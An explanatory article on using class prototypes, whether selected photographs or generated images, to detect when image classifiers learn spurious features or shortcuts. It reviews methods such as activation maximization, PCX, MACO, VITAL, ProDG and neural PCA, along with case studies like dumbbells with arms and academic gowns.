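# Using class prototypes to detect that a model learned the wrong concept

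## What a model was meant to learn and what it learned

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs one of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird" or "fountain". Its makers collect labelled pictures instead of writing down what a hummingbird looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The model can therefore learn a different concept from the intended concept, which is what its makers wanted it to recognize. The learned concept consists of the input features that drive the model's output for a class, on all inputs and not only those someone has tested. A class prototype is a single picture that represents the learned concept for a whole class, and some researchers hope that a person who looks at one can spot a mismatch before it causes errors.

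### How a picture becomes a score

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, and a classifier does arithmetic on them. The slides of a computer vision course, Stanford CS231n (2025), work through about the smallest possible case: a picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant. For cat the sum is

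0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The same arithmetic with the other two sets of weights gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship, so the output is "dog". Raw scores like these are called logits. Most classifiers then convert them into probabilities that add up to one, but the conversion keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

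Real classifiers have many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the final scores. In networks of 10 to 30 layers, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, explained, the first layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The final step is again a weighted sum, now over features instead of pixels. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the logit of class k for an image x as

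f_k(x) = w_k1 φ_1(x) + w_k2 φ_2(x) + … + w_kD φ_D(x) + b_k

where φ_j(x) is the strength of feature j in the image, w_kj is the weight of that feature for class k, and b_k is a constant. In the network they used to look for faults, D is 2,048.

Each feature adds its own term to a class's logit, even if it is unrelated to the class object. In a made-up example, a visible hummingbird adds 6 to the hummingbird logit, a bird feeder adds 4, and the highest logit of any other class is 3. The model would then classify a picture of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

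### Spurious features

Whether the feeder is a mistake depends on what the model's makers wanted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, calls a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Its running example is a model that should sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by their anatomy. The water behind a duck is then spurious evidence, though it would be relevant to someone sorting birds by habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people gather data, as when all the waterbird photographs in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling could remove the correlation with the signature, but waterbirds would still tend to appear on water.

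Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature is hard to define properly, but they give a workable definition using two sets. C is the set of all images that contain the class object, here a hummingbird. S is the set of all images that contain some feature, here a feeder. Both sets are drawn from all possible images, not just those in a dataset.

- The feature is *correlated* with the class if it often occurs together with the object but does not imply it. Some images then lie in both C and S, and some lie in S but outside C (feeders without birds).
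- A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class.
- A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough by itself to trigger the class, with no class object in the image.

In the invented numbers above, a feeder worth 4 points is harmful because it outscores the best rival on its own. A feeder worth 2 points would be spurious but harmless in this sense, because it would raise the score of real hummingbirds at feeders but never outscore the best rival on its own. People use context in much the same way, so a model that uses it is not necessarily broken.

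A spurious feature can harm a classifier in two ways. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier outputs the class on everything in C or S, so it also assigns the class to feeders without a bird. In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share a feature that appears more often in the training images of one of them. For example, fireboats and fountains both have jets of water, but more of the fireboat images show a jet, so a classifier may label fountains with jets as fireboats. Fountains are in the test set, so these errors lower the measured accuracy, which may prompt someone to look for the cause. A feeder without a bird may not belong to any class in the test set, in which case mislabeling it doesn't affect the measured accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the feeder error in real classifiers, state that monitoring test performance cannot detect a class extension.

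### What a test set cannot separate

Developers usually test a model by splitting their labelled pictures at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. The test pictures are new to the model but come from the same source, so whatever occurred together in training also occurs together in the test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when location no longer indicated the shape. A rule like this, which relies on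 spurious features and works only on data like the training data, is called a shortcut. The related failure in an agent that learns from rewards is called goal misgeneralization. Because all three rules fit the training pictures, training could not single out the intended one, and testing on similar pictures could not show which one the network had learned.

In a hypothetical hummingbird test of 200 images, 100 show a feeder, and 98 of those also show a hummingbird. The other 100 show neither. A rule that answers "hummingbird" when a hummingbird is present gets all 200 right, and one that answers "hummingbird" when a feeder is present gets 198. That difference of one percentage point is easy to attribute to a couple of hard images. A smaller test may show no difference at all. If it includes 25 feeder images from the same source, the chance that all of them show a hummingbird is 0.98 to the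 25th power, or about 60%.

Real collections may also contain images of hummingbirds at flowers. If we add 300 of these, with no feeder in sight, the feeder rule no longer fits the images, but a third rule, which accepts a bird or a feeder, still does.

| Rule for "hummingbird" | First test (200 images) | Test with 300 more birds (500 images) | 100 feeders without birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird present | 100% | 100% | 100% |
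| Feeder present | 99% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Bird or feeder present | 99% | 99.6% | 0% |

The third rule is the class extension. Its test score rises when the extra birds are added, because the two lone feeders make up a smaller share of the test set.

This also happens outside contrived examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation is not a spurious feature, so this result shows only that models with equal test scores can behave differently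 on other data. A more relevant experiment used 100 versions of a language model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). For each version, they then measured the correlation between the share of women in a profession and how similar the model rated sentences about that profession to sentences about women. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The versions relied on gender to very different degrees, and their test scores did little to identify which relied on it most.

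Researchers only partly understand why models so often learn shortcuts. The 2024 survey lists several reasons: labels give the answer without explaining it, training tends to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, and the spurious feature is sometimes less noisy than the relevant one.

The obvious remedy is a test that breaks the correlation. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) builds such tests from generated pictures of four dog breeds. In one of them, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another stand in a jungle, while every bulldog in the test stands on a mountain. A network with ordinary training got 65.65% of the test right. Tests like this work, but Lynch and colleagues knew which backgrounds to change because they had chosen the backgrounds themselves. With feeders, someone would have to suspect the problem before collecting photographs to test for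 it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a good result on one deliberately different test may also be luck, since a model can pass without having learned what the test was meant to check.

### Local and global explanations

One can try to find out directly what a model relies on instead of adding tests. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, for example by marking the pixels of a photograph that raised the hummingbird logit. A global explanation accounts for how the model treats a class, or inputs in general. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines global explanation more strictly, as an understanding of the model's whole logic, such as one can get by reading through a decision tree. No single picture provides that, so a prototype is global only in the weaker sense that it concerns a class rather than one photograph.

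A local explanation could well expose the feeder if someone asked about a photograph containing one and the explanation marked the feeder's pixels. It would not by itself show whether a feeder without the bird is enough for the model to predict the class. It also needs an input to explain, so what it can reveal depends on which inputs people have.

Global methods can have this limit too. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, describes the common ones as summaries of a model's average behavior across a dataset, and such an average misses whatever the dataset lacks. A prototype picked from existing photographs has the same problem. A generated prototype can avoid it because the logit formula scores any grid of pixels, including pictures no camera has taken, so a search for high scores can reach images outside the dataset. If a feeder adds 4 points to the hummingbird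 logit, drawing one into the picture raises the score even if the test set has no feeder without a bird. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, base their case for generated prototypes on this ability to find a model's failures whether or not a test set contains examples of them.

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed checking what a network had learned about a class by generating and inspecting an image of it. A network trained on forks, for example, should learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and that its color and size do not matter. When they generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had arms attached.

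### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for using prototypes to detect a wrong concept has four premises:

1. The method finds the inputs that the model scores highest for a class.
2. Those inputs show what drives the model on ordinary inputs.
3. A person looking at them can notice a departure from the intended concept, even one that nobody suspected beforehand.
4. The departure leads to errors on inputs that the test set lacks.

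If all four claims are true, someone who inspects a prototype can anticipate errors that no amount of ordinary testing would reveal. But any one of the claims could be false even if the other three are true.

A search for the highest-scoring picture cannot try every combination of pixel values, because a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. A practical method starts with some picture and improves it step by step, so it may stop at a high score that is not the highest.

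Even a perfect search would not establish the second premise. The top-scoring picture is by definition an extreme case, and ordinary photographs score well below it. A picture full of feeders might score higher than any photograph of a real hummingbird, even if feeders rarely change how the model classifies ordinary photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they have no formal proof that prototypes will be informative for every model and use, and they propose using them alongside test scores, not instead of them.

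The third premise matters most in practice, because someone who already suspects feeders can photograph some. But it holds only when the departure is visible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings of JPEG compression, the standard way of shrinking image files. They then trained networks on copies of the dataset in which a growing share of the pictures used their class's setting. As that share rose, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression, but it fell on the original test pictures once the link was strong. The networks had learned to use traces of compression that are largely invisible to the human eye, so a person could look at them in a prototype for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Stojnić and colleagues created the strong links themselves, but they also measured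 a weak one in the original ImageNet, so the problem is not purely artificial.

The distinction between spurious and harmful features also matters for the fourth premise. If a feeder adds 2 points to the hummingbird logit, a generated prototype may well include one. But if the best rival class scores 3, the model never classifies a feeder alone as "hummingbird". The prototype alone doesn't show whether the feeder is a harmful feature or only a spurious one. Testing the model on photographs of feeders without birds does, and these are easy to get once the prototype has raised the suspicion.

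## How a prototype of a class is produced

A prototype of a class can be either a photograph, chosen from a collection because a trained classifier scores it highly for that class, or a new picture generated to get a high score. Photographs are easy to interpret but can only show what is in the collection. Generated pictures don't have this limit, but they look like noise unless the generation process has extra constraints, and every constraint adds features to the picture or keeps them out for reasons unrelated to the model.

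### Selecting photographs

The simplest way to select prototypes from a collection of photographs is to run the model on all of them, sort them by their logit for one class, and keep the top few. It helps to ignore the labels. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) did this for an ImageNet network with 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class. The nine photographs with the highest logit for a class often included one from a different class. For example, some photographs of leopards and lizards had a high ostrich logit.

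Top-scoring photographs do not show which features raise the logit and which merely appear alongside them. In the earlier invented example, a visible hummingbird adds 6 points and a feeder adds 4, so the top photographs show both. But they would look much the same if the feeder added nothing, as long as most hummingbirds in the collection were at feeders. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as a main reason to generate pictures instead. They also see an advantage in photographs, because a collection covers the whole range of scores, including images the model scores moderately, whereas a generated picture is usually an extreme case.

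Part of the problem goes away if one sorts photographs by the reasons for their score. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, built a method called PCX (prototypical concept-based explanations) that works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the training photographs of a class.
2. For each photograph, work out how much each feature in a chosen layer contributed to the class's logit. In the final weighted sum, the contribution of feature j to class k is just the term w_kj φ_j(x). For earlier layers, PCX uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that goes backward through the network and divides the logit among the features of each layer.
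3. Treat the contributions as coordinates, so that each photograph becomes a point, and fit a chosen number of bell-shaped clusters (Gaussians) to the points.
4. Take the center of each cluster as a prototype. A center is a list of typical contributions and not a picture, so PCX displays the training photograph closest to it.

In the invented example, a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder has the contributions (6, 4) and one of a hummingbird at a flower has (6, 0), so they fall in separate clusters. If the feeder contributed nothing, both photographs would be at (6, 0) and the clusters would merge, however different the photographs looked.

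Dreyer and colleagues tested whether contributions sort photographs better than the features' raw activity does. They made one prototype for each of eight related animal classes, then assigned each new photograph to the class of the nearest prototype. For one network, averaged over several layers, this put 56% of the photographs in the right class when the prototypes were built from contributions, and at most 28% when they were built from activity.

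Each cluster has its own prototype, so a class can have several, such as one for each polar bear habitat, and someone has to choose how many. For example, ImageNet's "carton" class includes photographs of cats sitting in cartons, and the network uses cat features as evidence for "carton". If the class has few prototypes, these photographs are outliers, far from every cluster center, but with more prototypes they get one of their own. However, using more prototypes also makes them less stable, so different subsets of the photographs give less similar results. The estimated shape of a cluster is also unreliable when the cluster contains few photographs.

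Some of the oddities that PCX revealed were labeling mistakes. The "tiger cat" class included tigers, and the "passenger car" class, which is meant for railway carriages, included buses. In such cases the network may have learned exactly what its training data contained, and the labels already departed from the intended concept before training began.

Neural PCA, the method with which Neuhaus and colleagues found the hummingbird feeder, also selects training photographs.

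### Generating a picture by following the gradient

A generated prototype is the solution, or an attempt at the solution, of

x̂ = argmax_x h_c(x)

where h_c(x) is the logit of class c for the picture x, and "argmax" means the x for which that logit is largest. Researchers call this search activation maximization, and it is the basic form of feature visualization. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a picture of random pixel values.
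2. Compute the logit, along with its derivative with respect to every pixel value, which measures how much the logit would change if that value rose slightly.
3. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the logit: x ← x + η ∇h_c(x), where ∇h_c(x) is the list of derivatives and η sets the size of the step.
4. Go back to step 2, several hundred or several thousand times.

Training a network involves much the same calculation, except that training keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights.

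In the four-pixel classifier from the start, the cat logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its derivatives are the weights: 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 10, one update changes the picture from (56, 231, 24, 2) to (58, 226, 25, 22) and raises the cat logit from −96.8 to −53.8. Repeating this until every pixel reaches the end of its range gives (255, 0, 255, 255), with a logit of 587.6. This is the classifier's prototype of a cat. It is rather uninformative, because it shows which pixels count for and against "cat" but not how much. The fourth pixel has by far the largest weight, yet it looks the same as the first and third. In a network with many layers, the derivatives change whenever the picture does, so step 2 has to calculate them again each time.

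A prototype can be produced by maximizing either the class's logit or its probability, but the probability also rises when rival logits fall. If two classes each have a logit of 5, the first has a probability of 50%. Raising its logit to 8 increases this to 95%, but so does lowering the other class's logit to 2, which would give a picture of what the rival class is not. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from logits, though they are unsure whether this is the reason, since probabilities may just be harder to optimize. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks that classify pathology images, also found that raw logits gave the most recognizable pictures, after 8,192 steps.

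### Noise, and what each remedy adds

Without further constraints, the loop produces something like television static, which the network still scores very highly. One reason is the number of pixel values. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a picture has a derivative of only 0.0001 in size. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction raises the logit, adds about 15 points to it, and nobody would notice the change. The search can therefore raise the score a lot without drawing a bird. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the noise forms fine, repetitive patterns. They suspect layers that skip across the picture in strides or pool neighboring values, because these create a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives.

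All the remedies limit which pictures the search can reach or tends to produce. Many amount to maximizing h_c(x) − λR(x) instead of h_c(x), where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ is its weight.

**Penalties on sharp changes.** The most common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A related method is to blur the picture slightly at every step. Nguyen and colleagues got fairly good pictures with total variation alone. *SALVE* (2025) combines it with a penalty on large pixel values and with random transformations. But real edges and fine textures are also sharp changes, so the penalty suppresses them along with the noise. Stojnić and colleagues trained their networks to use compression traces, which are faint, fine-grained patterns. A penalty like this would probably remove any sign of them from the prototype.

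**Random shifts, rotations and rescaling.** Before each step, the program moves, turns or resizes the picture by a random amount, so only patterns that still raise the logit afterwards keep growing. This removes most of the noise that depends on exact pixel positions, but it may also remove anything else that depends on position. The toy network of Geirhos and colleagues told stars from moons by where they were in the picture, and a prototype of "star" made with large random shifts could hardly show that.

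Even with both remedies, the pictures tend to fill up with repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this by first producing a blurry object and then sharpening mainly the middle of the picture. The results look more like photographs, most of which have one object in the center. But the network may give ten ostrich heads a higher ostrich logit than one. If so, the repetition accurately reflected how the network behaves, and the remedy hid it.

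**Fourier parameterization.** Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that the broad ones change faster. They treated color similarly, using the correlations between colors in the training set. In principle, this doesn't change which picture is best, but the search takes a different path and may stop at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also affects which picture it finds.

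This approach stopped working well on newer, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that its pictures for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more energy in fine patterns than photographs do. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie), and people recognize objects mainly by phase. So their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average for ImageNet photographs, and the search changes only the phases. Every MACO prototype thus has the same overall mix of coarse and fine patterns, whatever the network has learned. This can matter when a network uses blur as evidence for a class, because a MACO picture cannot be blurrier overall than the average photograph. With PCX, Dreyer and colleagues found networks that do this for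 classes such as "Windsor tie", because many of the training photographs have a low resolution.

**Image generators.** The strongest constraint limits the search to pictures that a separate generator, trained on a large collection of real images, can produce. The loop then adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels. The pictures look realistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what from the generator. Fel and colleagues call it impossible, and avoided generators for that reason. If the generator learned from photographs in which hummingbirds are usually at feeders, it may draw a feeder because it has drawn a hummingbird. Someone who inspects the prototype would then attribute to the classifier an error it does not make.

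Another weakness of prompt-guided generators is that a prompt loses some of the information in the image it replaces, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The loss is mild for whole classes, because a class label makes a reasonable prompt. But a prompt that matches the label also describes the intended concept, which is a drawback when checking whether the classifier learned a different one.

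Olah and colleagues place all of these methods on a scale from unconstrained search to selecting examples from a dataset, with a very strong generator close to the dataset end. Stronger constraints make the pictures more like what the model will meet, but also make misleading correlations more likely. Probably no single point on this scale suits every purpose. For detecting a wrong concept, it seems sensible to make prototypes with two quite different constraints and compare them, since a feature that appears in both is less likely to come from either constraint.

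### Prototype Generation, step by step

Tagade and Rumbelow sit toward the weaker end of this scale. They want a picture with the highest possible logit for the class that also causes internal activity similar to that of natural images, and they reserve the word "prototype" for pictures that meet both conditions. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Fill a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with random values.
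2. Adjust it until the network gives every class roughly the same probability, by minimizing what they call the probability variance loss. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is about 0.1% each. The search then starts from a picture that does not already lean toward some class.
3. Apply the preprocessing that the network expects, which for ImageNet networks means shifting and scaling the pixel values by the averages and spreads of the training set.
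4. Rescale the picture by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, and shift it by up to half its width and height.
5. Compute two losses and combine them. The class loss is the negative of the class's logit, so lowering it raises the logit. The high-frequency loss penalizes large differences between adjacent pixels.
6. Change the pixels so as to reduce the combined loss, using Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the step size for each value based on its recent derivatives.
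7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been 512 updates.

Most of these techniques were already in use in 2017. This method differs from that of Olah and colleagues in that it starts from a different picture, adjusts pixels directly, adds a penalty, and uses much larger transformations.

| | Olah and colleagues | Tagade and Rumbelow |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | Fourier waves, with decorrelated colors | Raw pixels |
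| Starting picture | Random | Random, then balanced across classes |
| Penalty on sharp changes | None | Yes |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 more | Up to half the picture |
| Random rotation | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 180 degrees |
| Random rescaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Steps of Adam (rate 0.05) | 2,560 | 512 |

The 2017 settings are those Olah and colleagues used for the pictures in their article, most of which show features inside a network rather than classes. Tagade and Rumbelow ran a public reimplementation of that method on classes and concluded that the Fourier step makes the pictures less representative of natural images.

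They chose the transformations by testing 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shift on one class, goldfish, in one network. They kept the combination whose prototype caused internal activity most like the average over 100 goldfish photographs. Its average similarity was 0.564, only slightly above the 0.561 for a combination with rotations of up to 60 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the picture. Stronger or weaker transformations visibly change the prototype, so such a small difference in similarity gives little reason to believe one picture over another. Using goldfish photographs to choose the transformations also slightly weakens the claim that the method is independent of data, although it doesn't need photographs of a new class.

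Tagade and Rumbelow warn that too much regularization can give pictures that look pleasing but contain little information about the model. Their own settings would be a poor choice for detecting some faults. For instance, their search rotates the picture by up to 180 degrees, so it could not reveal that a network had learned that a class is always the right way up.

### Classes with more than one appearance

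All the generating methods so far try to produce the single best picture for a class, but in many classes the images look very different from one another. Nguyen and colleagues lead with the example of ImageNet's "grocery store" class, whose photographs include shelves of fruit and vegetables, a cashier at work, and the front of a shop across a parking lot. A search that starts from a random picture either settles on one of these facets or mixes fragments of several. Earlier researchers had found that starting from a different random picture usually leads to the same image, so repeating the search doesn't help much.

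Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting picture instead. For each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class, they recorded the activity of 4,096 units near the end of the network. They reduced each photograph's 4,096 numbers to a position on a two-dimensional map, where photographs that the network treats alike lie close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center and started the search from the result, a blurry picture with roughly the right layout and colors.

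For "grocery store", Nguyen and colleagues show eight resulting pictures, which include produce, a cashier and a storefront. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one of the produce pictures and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second for both. They trace this to training photographs labelled "grocery store" that show little but rows of fruit. A single prototype of a storefront would not have revealed this link between fruit and the label. Whether the link is a wrong concept depends on the makers' intentions, but someone who wanted to detect shops would want to know about it.

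Another experiment comes closer to revealing a spurious feature. For the "fishing reel" class, the search started from blends of two photographs, one of which showed a fish on grass. In some results, the search had added more fish but no reels. So fish seem to raise the logit for "fishing reel", at least in pictures of that kind. The natural next step would be to test the network on photographs of fish without tackle.

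The method can also miss a facet that appears in the photographs. The "bell pepper" photographs include a cluster of stuffed peppers, but a search from that cluster ended with a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the starting picture was too weak a guide, that the network never learned to connect stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are so common in the training data that they bias the search toward them. Only the second explanation concerns what the network learned about the class, so a facet's absence from the prototypes is weak evidence that the network ignores it. As with PCX, the user must also choose the number of facets by hand. And because the starting pictures come from photographs, nothing directs the search toward a facet that the collection lacks.

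Olah and colleagues get variety without clustering by generating several pictures at once and penalizing them for being similar. For one unit inside a network, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a furlike color and texture. But the penalty can itself introduce unrelated details. Olah and colleagues mention eyes as an example, so eyes in a varied picture may not reflect what the unit responds to.

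### Newer methods: VITAL and ProDG

Two recent methods produce much more legible pictures by relying more on something other than the classifier's logit. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes 50 random photographs of a class and records how active each channel is at every position, a channel being one feature detector that the network applies everywhere in the picture. It sorts these values for each channel and averages the sorted lists over the 50 photographs. It then adjusts a new picture until its sorted lists match the averages, without maximizing the logit at all. This discourages repetition, because a picture full of ostrich heads would have too many high values in the channels for heads.

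Görgün and colleagues used several methods to make pictures for the ImageNet classes, then had the same network, a ResNet-50, classify them. It assigned 99.9% of the VITAL pictures to the intended class, compared with 29% of those from MACO and 21% of those from the Fourier method. MACO and the Fourier method can score low even though they maximize the logit of the intended class, because nothing in them stops other logits from rising too. For the class "Maltese dog", the network's top answers for the MACO picture were "silky terrier" at 41% and "coral reef" at 20%. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, identified the right class for 67% of the VITAL pictures, 13% of the MACO pictures and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the VITAL pictures clearer and described them in words closer to the class names.

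However, VITAL reproduces the activity that is typical of the class, whether or not this activity affects the logit, so it can mislead a search for wrong concepts. Suppose most of the 50 hummingbird photographs include a feeder, and the network has a channel for feeders to which the hummingbird class gives a weight of zero. Matching the typical activity would still favor a picture with a feeder, which would wrongly suggest that the model uses feeders as a spurious feature for recognizing hummingbirds.

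Görgün and colleagues deal with this in one version of their method by multiplying each activity by its relevance to the class, which they compute with the same kind of backward procedure as PCX. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the unweighted picture shows a whole mushroom, while the weighted one shows only the cap and the color of the spore print. They describe the choice as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, and they use the unweighted version for their main results on classes. The weighted version is probably better for finding a wrong concept, even if its pictures are harder to recognize.

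They also tested the effect of wrong reference photographs. After they added 20 photographs from other classes, the share of pictures that CLIP could identify fell from 67% to 47%, but the network itself still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class. The prototype therefore depends on the choice of photographs, and the network's own classification does not reveal a bad choice. This dependence also makes it easy to show different facets of a class. For three classes, they sorted the training photographs into ten clusters and made one picture for each cluster.

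*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses no photographs. It uses FLUX, a large text-to-image generator, to make prototypes for channels rather than classes. It first generates pictures from all the class names and finds the name that best suits each channel. It then adjusts the numerical form of that prompt to increase the channel's *purity*, which is the channel's activity at the spot where it is strongest, divided by the overall size of all the channels' activities there (the square root of the sum of their squares). If there were only two channels, with activities 3 and 4, the first would have a purity of 3/5, or 0.6. A purity of 1 would mean that no other channel is active at that spot.

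Network features are usually spread over several channels, so ProDG also searches for a way to recombine the channels into purer ones. It alternates between improving the recombination and improving the prompts for 15,000 rounds. It adjusts the final weights so that the logits stay exactly the same. To explain a photograph, it picks the channels that contributed most to the predicted class and generates several pictures for each channel. A person inspecting a whole class would have to assemble its concept from pictures like these.

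This guarantee covers the classifier's outputs but not the pictures. ProDG penalizes prompts that move far from the class name they started with. Without this penalty the pictures become less coherent, so some of their coherence must come from the class names and what FLUX associates with them. If the prompt for a channel that detects feeders starts as "hummingbird", the penalty would tend to keep a bird in the picture, and the viewer may wrongly conclude that the channel detects birds.

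Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator introduces bias and that specialized fields would need their own generators. This somewhat undercuts their main intended use, which is explaining classifiers in fields such as healthcare, where the original images are confidential. FLUX may not be able to generate a convincing image of a tissue sample, and someone would have to train its replacement on medical images.

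## Classes whose prototypes showed the wrong thing

For some classes with suspicious prototypes, researchers have tested whether the odd feature causes errors, but they have not tested this for the best-known class.

### Dumbbells with an arm attached

When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells in 2015, the pictures also showed parts of a muscular weightlifter. They guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The only constraint they describe is that the picture should have statistics like those of natural images, such as similar neighboring pixels. That constraint could not produce an arm, so the arm very probably came from the network.

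The picture suggests that the network might fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on a rack, and that it might classify a bare, flexed arm as "dumbbell". A test set with enough dumbbells on racks would reveal the first error, but an ordinary test set would probably miss the second. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report testing for either error, so their example supports the idea that a prototype can reveal an unexpected feature, but not that the feature causes errors.

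Later work by Neuhaus and colleagues provides some indirect support. For each of 100 classes, including "dumbbell", they collected photographs that networks assign to the class even though the object is absent. Networks trained on ImageNet therefore do apply "dumbbell" to images without dumbbells, though not necessarily to images of arms.

### Academic gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow tested what their prototypes suggested about two related classes in ResNet-18, a fairly small ImageNet network. The classes were "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square graduation cap. The gown prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the mortarboard prototype had only a faint one. The researchers predicted that the network would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people, and that it would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible.

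For the first prediction, they collected 50 internet photographs for each skin-color group and tried to match the groups in quality, setting and size. For the second, they compared photographs of mortarboards with and without a face, making sure no gown was visible in those with a face.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
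| Gowns, lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | – |
| Gowns, darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | – |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both results go in the predicted direction, but the first is weak. With 50 photographs per group, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.094

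The gap of 12.5 points is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors. If skin color made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time. A score of 72.5% is also impossible on 50 photographs, because 36 correct answers give 72% and 37 give 74%. Both percentages would fit groups of 40, but the gap would then be only about 1.2 standard errors.

The mortarboard result is stronger. Tagade and Rumbelow give no group sizes for it, but with 50 photographs in each group the gap of 21.8 points would be about 2.9 standard errors. Faces, or something that comes with them such as shoulders and collars, seem to have pushed the network toward "academic gown" in particular. The average probability of that class rose by 0.20, twice as much as the probability of "mortarboard" fell. A cap also takes up less of the picture when a face is visible, which could lower accuracy by itself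 but would not obviously explain that rise.

The better-supported error is also easier to find without a prototype. Confusing two ImageNet classes lowers measured accuracy, and this confusion might well appear in a list of the most frequent ones. ImageNet's labels don't record skin color, so an ordinary test could easily miss a difference between the two groups of gown wearers. A prototype would be more useful for finding that difference, but there is too little evidence to conclude that its prediction was correct.

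Tagade and Rumbelow add that lighter-skinned people are overrepresented in ImageNet's training photographs, but they give no count. They chose these two classes separately from the 11 random classes in their other experiments, so even if both predictions are right, we can't infer how often a suspicious prototype leads to a correct prediction.

### Splitting a class into components

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, neural PCA, makes several pictures per class, each for a different part of the class's logit. It is based on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a set of points varies most:

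1. For each training photograph of class k, list the 2,048 terms w_kj φ_j(x) that add up to the logit, apart from the constant b_k. Call this list ψ_k(x).
2. Average these lists over all the training photographs of the class. Call the average m_k.
3. Find the directions v_1, v_2 and so on, all at right angles to one another, along which the lists differ most from their average.
4. For any picture x, calculate the contribution of each component l:

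α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ_k(x) − m_k) · v_l)

The logit is then the class's average logit plus all the α_l(x).

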